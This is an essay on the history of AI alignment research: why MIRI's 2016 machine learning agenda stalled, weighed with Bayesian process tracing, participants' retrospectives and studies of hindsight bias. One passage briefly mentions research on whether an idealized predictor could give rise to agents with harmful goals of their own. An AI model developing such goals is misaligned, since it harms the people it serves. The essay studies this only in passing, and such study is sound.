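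Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had chosen most of them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, not because anyone had a strong intuition that progress was possible. Soares and Fallenstein had set a stricter standard in 2014, when they looked for concrete problems that allowed immediate progress. Taylor believed that researchers on logical uncertainty had sensed that some solution existed before anyone found logical induction. The machine learning agenda also took on more of the alignment problem at once, including how to specify goals in the real world.

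Taylor's strong preference for theory over experiment also mattered. She called it a personal bias and wasn't sure how far the field as a whole should share it. The eight problems turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory because they had no clear mathematical standard for a good solution, while agent foundations had clearer standards. For the sandwich problem, it wasn't even clear that anyone could state the problem in recognizable mathematical terms.

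Taylor also kept finding other things that felt better to work on. She turned to logical induction around September 2016, and to the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November and December. She thought this was mostly the right decision, since she expected more from the other work, but that it made "the official story somewhat misleading". At the end of February 2017, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) still introduced the agenda as a set of problems "we're working on".

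A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the stall. Taylor already had a research post at MIRI and spent much of her time there on other projects. In the update that described the new agenda, MIRI also announced a $300,000 donation from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, then the second largest in its history. Soares wrote that it had let MIRI carry out its growth plans more quickly and confidently. Researchers' time was a more plausible constraint. In October 2016 Soares thought MIRI had probably spent too much of the year writing up results and proposals, including this agenda.

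The difficulty of the problems is harder to separate from MIRI's framing, because how hard a problem is depends on what counts as solving it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind took up a related question in their work on learning from human preferences, but they settled for an experimental result with no guarantee. A system that could trick the observer in the sandwich example might also trick the people comparing the video clips in their experiments, so they hadn't solved Taylor's problem. But they had made progress by a standard that more machine learning researchers accepted.

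Taylor instead came to think that some of the essential problems were philosophically hard, meaning that people's current ideas about them were too confused to turn into mathematics. If so, a larger team of mathematicians might not have made much more progress than she did.

### MIRI's scores and forecasts

In April 2017, MIRI published Soares's scores for its progress in five areas. Each score was based on the largest result in that area, with 1 meaning limited progress and 5 meaning sizable progress. Most of the machine learning agenda belonged to the last two areas in the table.

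| Area | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how an agent learns about a world it is part of | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter systems | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance (safety when the goals are slightly wrong) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (stating the right goals) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

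Only the two areas connected with machine learning fell short of the 2016 forecasts. A general shortage of money should have slowed the others too. Error tolerance had also scored 1 in 2015, before the agenda existed, when Soares had expected a 3. That fits the view that the problems in error tolerance were hard, although MIRI may have given them too little time in both years.

The strategy update that contains these scores also explains why MIRI's senior staff now expected AGI sooner. They cited AlphaGo's success, the money and talent flowing into AI, the leading groups that had made AGI their stated goal, and clearer signs that such groups could be profitable. If AGI arrived sooner, it was more likely to share features with the machine learning systems of the time, presumably because researchers would have less time to replace their methods.

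Taylor had planned for this situation from the beginning. Her workshop slides, which MIRI (2016) posted the previous August, assume that AGI might arrive within 20 years and might be much like current machine learning. The agenda should therefore have looked more useful in April 2017 than when MIRI announced it. Yet Soares forecast only limited progress in both of its areas, which is further evidence that doubt about scaling wasn't the main obstacle.

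The forecasts for 2017 may also have been low because they covered only public results, and MIRI was making some of its research private to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI. Its plan to hire engineers shows that its staff weren't against all practical work.

But Taylor had moved on to studying, with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, whether an idealized method of prediction could give rise to agents with harmful goals of their own. MIRI considered this closest to a topic in agent foundations. If the framing explanation is right, we would expect the leader of a stalled machine learning project to do roughly this next.

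### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider Van Evera's named tests unnecessary, because evidence supports a hypothesis to a greater or lesser degree and any sharp division into types is artificial. They use Bayes' rule instead. For evidence E and two rival hypotheses, F and R, the rule is

(odds of F against R after seeing E) = (odds before) × P(E | F) / P(E | R).

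P(E | F) is how probable the evidence would be if F were true. To estimate it, the historian imagines a world where F is true and asks how surprising the document would be there, then does the same for R. The last fraction in the formula is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the document is equally surprising in both worlds and gives us no reason to favor F or R.

Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who might have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. To judge how probable the glove would be if A were innocent, the police must first decide who else might have done it.

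Taylor wrote that the problems were very difficult, and added that she preferred theory and lacked a clear standard for solutions. She did not blame a shortage of money, staff or computers. This is evidence of the reasons she gave, whether or not they were the actual causes.

Suppose first that there are only two hypotheses. F is that MIRI's framing was the main cause of the stall, and R is that a shortage of resources was. Both start with a probability of one half. The following probabilities are invented:

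- Taylor's account has a probability of 0.10 if framing was the main cause and 0.02 if a shortage was, because a project leader who lacked money or colleagues would probably have mentioned it.
- Soares's scores have a probability of 0.50 under framing and 0.25 under a shortage, because a shortage should have held back other areas too.

The likelihood ratios are 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 and 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. Together they give odds of 10 to 1, so the probability that framing was the main cause rises from 50 to 91 percent. (Taylor and Soares worked together, so their judgements aren't independent. The probability of the scores must be the one that applies once we know about Taylor's account.)

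This result depends on leaving out the explanation that Taylor put first. Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new prior probabilities for all the hypotheses whenever a new one turns up. With three hypotheses, each starts at one third.

| Main cause | Probability of Taylor's account | Probability of Soares's scores | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 21% |
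| Shortage of resources | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 2% |
| The problems were too hard | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 77% |

Each final probability is the row's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.235. The probability of framing has fallen from 91 to 21 percent, but it is still ten times that of a shortage of resources, because those two rows haven't changed. The evidence mainly supported a third hypothesis that we hadn't listed, rather than eliminating either of these two.

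Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest that about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, is decisive. Here the evidence favors framing over a shortage by 10 decibels and difficulty over framing by less than 6. Neither is close to decisive, even though the numbers were chosen to give clear results.

The result depends most on the 0.10 assigned to Taylor's account under the framing hypothesis. People whose standards suit a problem badly may well conclude that the problem is too hard. Someone who thinks this likely might raise the figure to 0.30, the same as under the difficulty hypothesis. Framing would then have a final probability of 45 percent and difficulty 54 percent. Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are always partly arbitrary in historical work, and think they are mainly useful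 for showing where two people disagree. Here the disagreement is over whether a theorist's report that a problem is too hard is evidence that the problem is hard or that the theorist's standards suit it badly.

The calculation also assumes that only one hypothesis is true, which is why each one refers to the "main" cause. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends allowing for rival explanations that can be true together. The best reading of Taylor's account may be that the problems were too hard for people who wanted to solve them by theory alone. Neither the framing row nor the difficulty row describes this properly.

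### What the silence about money is worth

Failing to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. The British education charity TASO, in its *Process tracing briefing*, borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change. If you feel no coins, there almost certainly aren't any. Van Evera gives a less certain case. Some historians think American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 so they could seize the Philippines, but the leaders' diaries and letters mention no such plot. How much this counts against the theory depends on whether conspirators would have written it down.

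Taylor had no strong reason to hide a shortage of money. She was writing for other researchers, not asking for donations, and a shortage would have been a less embarrassing explanation than a badly chosen set of problems. But she may have planned around a small budget from the start, in which case she could have written an honest account that never mentioned money. If we raise the probability that she would give this account under a shortage from 0.02 to 0.08, the final probability of the shortage hypothesis rises from 2 to 8 percent.

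Taylor mentions money once in her account, as one of the rewards for research that outsiders can understand. She had earlier counted ease of understanding as a significant advantage of the machine learning agenda, though not a main one. The hope of outside support may therefore have played a small part in starting the agenda, even if a lack of funds didn't stop it.

MIRI's public documents have the opposite bias. A charity has good reason to tell donors that more money would help a new project, and little reason to announce that the project is going badly. MIRI's appeal to donors in autumn 2016 is therefore weak evidence that money was the obstacle. The cheerful description of the agenda in February 2017 is another reason for caution, because the agenda's leader had by then spent months on other things.

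Taylor was also speaking only for herself. MIRI had said that LaVictoire, Critch, Carey and Stuart Armstrong were working on these problems too, and any of them might have given different reasons. Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, which was too late to explain the slow progress in 2016 but may help explain why the agenda didn't recover.

MIRI may have better evidence, since Bourgon said in October 2016 that staff kept a rough record of their hours and what they worked on. If the five researchers spent many hours on the eight problems and got nowhere, difficulty would be the more likely explanation. If they hardly worked on the problems, Taylor's preference for other work would matter more, and it would be too early to conclude that the problems were too hard.

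## What participants say looking back

Jessica Taylor explained why MIRI's machine learning agenda had stalled in a 2017 account, when the events were still recent. The people in the table below wrote between 2021 and 2026, after neural networks had worked far better than most of them expected.

| Writer | Year | What the account stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger, MIRI | 2021 | MIRI expected other methods to lead, and looked for designs that would be easier to align |
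| Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, machine learning researchers | 2022 | Mathematical approaches suit deep learning badly |
| Gwern Branwen, independent writer | 2023 | Neural networks looked a very long way off |
| Duncan Sabien, MIRI | 2025 | The type of AI made little difference to the danger |
| Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | 2026 | The early conceptual work was valuable, and the later turn did harm |
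| Wei Dai, an early writer on decision theory | 2026 | MIRI's own strategy was poor |

None of them gives a shortage of money or computing power as the reason safety researchers stayed away from neural networks.

### MIRI's bet

In 2021 a critic wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Bensinger agreed, and thought it was true in two ways. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky hadn't expected neural networks to matter much. He had expected some other approach, neither neural networks nor the hand-written rules of early AI, to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also thought nobody would align deep learning systems in time, so it tried to find kinds of AI that would be easier to align. Its staff expected this to fail, but thought the possible benefit made it worth trying.

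Bensinger gives two reasons, framing and doubt about scaling, and MIRI's documents support both. In its April 2017 strategy update, MIRI acknowledged that AlphaGo had taken existing techniques further than its staff expected, and in 2018 it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent.

Bensinger's account of the years before that is weaker evidence, because he only began thinking about machine learning and AGI risk in 2013 and was passing on an impression of what colleagues had believed. He recalled that around 2010 MIRI had no firm view of how AGI would arrive, but expected it to require some new insight into how intelligence works and thought it less likely to come from applying more computing power to a slightly altered old method.

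Sabien went further in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky, meaning that Yudkowsky's conclusions didn't depend on it. As Sabien understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Yudkowsky had guesses, and some were wrong, but he thought any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe.

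This plausibly describes why Yudkowsky thought AI was dangerous, but not how MIRI chose its research. Taylor gave the progress of deep learning as her reason for starting the 2016 agenda, so the type of AI did affect what at least some of MIRI's researchers thought they should study. Sabien himself allows that the architecture would matter if one kind made reliable alignment possible at all, and MIRI's bet was based on the belief that one kind did.

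Yudkowsky is modest about his past predictions. When Ngo asked him whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI, he answered "not especially that come to mind". In the same exchange, he gave some credit to Dario Amodei's view of scaling because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected this kind of network to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

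### How neural networks looked in 2008

Gwern defended Yudkowsky in 2023 against the charge that he had dismissed neural networks altogether. In Gwern's reading, Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could see what the networks were doing, which made them a poor choice for very powerful systems. Yudkowsky, Gwern and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at them were wrong about how soon neural networks would succeed.

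Gwern finds it hard to convey how unimpressive neural networks were in 2008. Human brains are networks of neurons, so in principle something similar had to work. But even Jürgen Schmidhuber, an enthusiastic promoter of his laboratory's research, could point to little more than success in a contest to recognize handwritten digits. Gwern says only Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was right about the timing. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because computers were getting faster and partly because of discoveries in neuroscience that turned out to have little to do with the leading systems.

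A reader challenged Gwern's account by citing a recorded 2007 talk at Google, in which Geoffrey Hinton described a network that learned to reproduce handwritten digits without labels before learning to identify them. The reader thought this was the first qualitative leap in decades, because a network could now learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. The talk shows that someone looking for promising signs could have found one, although it too was about handwritten digits.

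Doubts about scaling lasted well past 2008, even in well-funded places. In *What just happened?*, Ngo remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody at DeepMind apart from Legg sympathized with this view. If he is right, access to one of the world's best laboratories was not enough to convince people that deep learning would scale easily.

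Another LessWrong participant blamed the community's ideas for its surprise. They wrote that early members had expected intelligence to need some kind of symbolic reasoning, and so focused on explicit utility functions and formal decision theory. On this account, that framing caused the doubt about scaling. Gwern's account doesn't depend on the framing, since people with no interest in utility functions also doubted scaling.

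### A field that resists theory

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 for people who wanted to do AI safety research but didn't know how machine learning progresses. They explained that researchers choose a goal, find a way to measure success, then try many small changes and see which help. Theory has contributed little, and often can't explain why a technique works even after researchers have widely adopted it.

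Hendrycks and Woodside's main example is computer vision. In the 1980s many capable researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, control theory and models of probability. This approach didn't solve the problem, and deep learning took over in the 2010s. Hendrycks and Woodside compare these researchers to someone who wants to build a robot that delivers mail and begins by studying differential geometry. They argue that researchers can't choose which method will succeed, however attractive a mathematical solution would be.

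If they are right, MIRI's problem was its method, and a larger budget for the same method would not have helped. But their history of vision is also an argument for the experimental research they wanted. They wrote it knowing which approach had won, and someone in 1985 couldn't have drawn the same lesson from the evidence available then.

Hendrycks and Woodside also find it hard to imagine that safety researchers in the late 2000s could have invented any technique that would still be useful, because new methods in machine learning sometimes replace most of what came before, as happened in vision after AlexNet. Datasets, trained people and research communities survive such changes. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors to teach it by 2022. This suggests that, at least before 2012, safety groups lost more by recruiting few machine learning researchers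 than by running few early experiments. But adversarial examples, which researchers found a year after AlexNet's victory, are still studied.

### Was the turn the mistake?

Ngo published two retrospectives in August 2026. In the first, he defended the early conceptual work, including MIRI's results on how programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. He argued that science advances by developing new concepts, and that AI safety went wrong when it adopted the habits of engineering.

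Ngo's readers disagreed about the history of science. One pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and thought it unfair to blame scientists for not having the theory first. Another replied that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier research into heat, although Black was an experimenter rather than a theorist in the modern sense. Neither account supports spending years on theory without experiments. One reader doubted that intelligence has a simple theory at all, and Ngo answered that people could have had the same doubt about motion before Newton or life before Darwin.

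In his second retrospective, Ngo dates the turn to around when OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. He thinks safety researchers then began to justify their projects by predicting their effects on the world, and that almost any project could pass this test if its author wanted it to. MIRI had worked differently. As Ngo points out, Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI looked for problems that people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were much simpler.

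Ngo also criticizes his own part in the change. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* describes his attempt to restate concerns about alignment in the basic concepts of machine learning, which was in some sense the main aim of his paper on alignment and deep learning. He now considers that effort "a significant mistake" and says that Open Philanthropy pushed for it too. In his account, then, a funder helped change the field's framing, so resources influenced ideas. His testimony is better evidence that this happened after 2015 than that such influence explains anything earlier.

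Some of his readers offered a simpler explanation of why safety researchers ended up making AI more capable. One thought that improving AI systems was much easier than aligning them. If so, the community may have had no better option, so its poor results don't show that it chose badly.

Wei Dai objected that Ngo had been too kind to MIRI. He thinks people are generally very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Dai wrote that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan.

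Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, that he could not remember or find a clear retraction until much later, and that Taylor had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating the case, but he gives a similar account in *What just happened?*. He understands that MIRI considered it infeasible to align AGI built with existing methods and used this to justify trying to build its own. He refers readers to Dai's comment for the details.

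Dai and Ngo disagree about whether MIRI's plan was sensible. Ngo thinks it would have failed harmlessly because its first step was to solve agent foundations. But both accounts imply that extra money in 2016 would have paid for more theory, and then perhaps for an unusual kind of AI, rather than for experiments on neural networks.

### The Facebook recollection

One participant in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* checked an old memory against the record, which is rare. A commenter called Yarrow wrote that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky was still claiming that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Yarrow asked why Yudkowsky had later changed his mind without explanation, and took the silence as part of a pattern of not admitting mistakes.

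Another reader said the claim seemed to be made up and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, in which he said that the systems usually called good old-fashioned AI would never be generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Yarrow insisted that the conversation had taken place in a Facebook group about AI risk and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his view after 2008. A third reader asked Yarrow to find the Facebook post.

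On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook exchanges, Yarrow added a correction to the comments. Yarrow reported having "misremembered some important details" and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. In the correction, Yarrow dates the exchanges to around 2016–2018 and names a second person from MIRI, Rob Bensinger. The same correction appears in another discussion, where Yarrow's original recollection, which placed the conversation in or around 2017, is crossed out.

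The correction removes the evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in those years. It doesn't establish that he favoured deep learning, and his admission to Fridman shows that he changed his mind about how far neural networks could go.

The claim was open to doubt even before Yarrow looked at the record, because the date had changed between tellings and Yudkowsky would have had to adopt a view after 2008 that he had firmly rejected that year. Alternatives to deep learning also include far more than symbolic AI, such as evolutionary methods, programs that write other programs, and many statistical techniques. Someone who heard Yudkowsky or Bensinger express doubts about deep learning could easily remember it years later as support for symbolic AI, its best-known rival.

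In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky mocked the habit of sorting every proposal into a logical or a connectionist camp, connectionism being the older name for research on neural networks. He wasn't defending neural networks, and in the discussion of the post he called himself no fan of neurons. He did write with enthusiasm about a robotics project that used them, but its researchers understood in detail how the mechanism worked. He disliked systems that their makers didn't understand, so the 2008 record agrees with Gwern and Bensinger better than with the claim that he preferred symbolic AI.

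### What hindsight does to memory

Yarrow misremembered what somebody else had said. People also misremember what they themselves expected, and psychologists have measured how.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. Other groups read a false result, and they too found the outcome they had read about more likely. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the effect remained.

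Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. Most recalled them as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

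Hindsight can make framing seem more important than it was. Suppose a researcher in 2012 gave neural networks a 10 percent chance of leading to AGI, but now remembers giving them 30 percent. Doubt about scaling might be enough to explain why the researcher spent several years on logic with the lower estimate. But that explanation looks inadequate if the researcher remembers 30 percent, so they will look for another, such as too much attachment to theory.

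Gwern's account is less prone to this error because he remembers being wrong. But it is also comfortable for early members of the community, because nobody in particular is to blame if almost everyone was wrong.

People have trouble identifying the causes of their own choices too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The leftmost pair was chosen by 12 percent of shoppers, the next two by 17 and 31 percent, and the rightmost by 40 percent. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with whatever cause seems plausible, much as an observer would.

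In a community that values arguments, an argument seems the most plausible reason for choosing a research topic. Few people would volunteer that they were influenced by a colleague's enthusiasm, the skills they happened to have or the kind of job they could get. So if participants cite ideas and not resources, that doesn't show that resources had no effect. Leaving out resources also exaggerates the role of framing.

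The stocking experiment is an extreme case, because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. Researchers who choose an agenda usually discuss it for months and can remember what they said. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately what they are thinking at the time, but are less reliable when they infer the causes later. This is a reason to trust the 2013 transcript of Yudkowsky's objections to learning systems.

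### How a field agreed on a story about perceptrons

AI researchers have had a similar argument about why work on neural networks stopped. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed the perceptron, an early neural network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks can't do. The usual story is that their proofs persuaded people to abandon neural networks until the 1980s.

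A small example shows the kind of limit they studied. A single unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of its connections and θ is a threshold. We want it to output 1 when exactly one input is 1. It must then stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must turn on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are 1. No choice of strengths can give the right answer in all four cases.

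Researchers knew in the 1960s that a network with another layer of units in between can do it, but they lacked a good general way to train such a network. Minsky and Papert judged that extending their analysis to multilayer networks would be fruitless, but they had no proof that these networks would fail.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that a proof alone couldn't explain the decline of neural network research. Neural network researchers already knew about many of the limits Minsky and Papert described in *Perceptrons*, and disagreed with them about what these implied. Interest was falling before the book came out, while symbolic AI was gaining institutions and large grants from the US Defense Department's research agency. Some people kept working on neural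 networks through the 1970s.

The simple story survived because it was useful to both sides. Supporters of symbolic AI could say that mathematics had settled the matter. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, their supporters could say that a single technical obstacle had held the field back and that they had now removed it.

Argument and funding were also harder to separate than the story suggests. In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, Papert acknowledged some hostility behind the work on *Perceptrons*. He and Minsky were motivated partly by the money and effort going to neural network projects they considered misguided. So they meant the argument to affect the funding, and a historian who credited only one of the two would miss the connection between them.

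People who favour experiments and MIRI's staff otherwise disagree, but they have a similar reason to tell the story of AI safety as one about ideas. The first group can say they corrected a theoretical error, and MIRI's staff can say they stuck to a principle while others compromised. Neither side gains much from a history in which MIRI couldn't find suitable engineers or people happened to take jobs at companies. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the framing explanation than agreement between opponents would normally be, though the explanation could still be true.

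### Weighing the accounts

The date of a statement matters most, particularly whether the speaker already knew the outcome. The 2013 transcript is better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed that year than anything he or Sabien could say in 2025. It also matters when the speaker arrived, since a long-serving employee may be repeating what older colleagues said.

Several participants have a stake in the answer, which is a reason to treat their accounts with caution but not to ignore them. Sabien was defending MIRI in a discussion about whether to give it $6 million. Hendrycks and Woodside were recruiting people to the kind of research they favour in their history. Ngo is now enthusiastic about using agent foundations to align neural networks, so he has a reason to think well of the early theory.

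Specific claims are useful because other people can check them. Ngo's memory of Leike's presentation includes the year, the audience and the forecast, so slides or another listener could confirm it. A claim that the community was generally too theoretical would be much harder to test. But Yarrow's recollection was also specific, down to the type of Facebook group, and the details made it sound more reliable than it was.

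When a recollection and a document from the time disagree, the document is usually better evidence of what somebody said. It may not show why they said it, and it can be less candid than a later account, as MIRI's February 2017 description of its machine learning agenda was.

Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Sabien told potential donors that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, although he still thought it had been the right bet. MIRI's spending reached $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, so a lack of money probably didn't cause the failure. An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work supplied the main result of one MIRI paper, made a similar admission in the discussion of Ngo's first retrospective. They wrote that the subject has little connection with the AI systems people are now building,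 though they still enjoy it as mathematics and philosophy.

When weighing a person's recollection, the interest that matters is the one they have when they speak. Ngo admits that he once voted down a post criticizing the community's attitude to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The admission is embarrassing, and there is little reason to doubt it. But it also supports his argument in 2026 that the community was too deferential to those companies.

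Accounts that agree may also share a source. Ngo, Dai and Taylor may count as only one witness to MIRI's plan to build its own AGI. Ngo's description of the plan refers to Dai's comment, and Dai relied partly on what Taylor had told him years earlier. Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she was in a good position to know.
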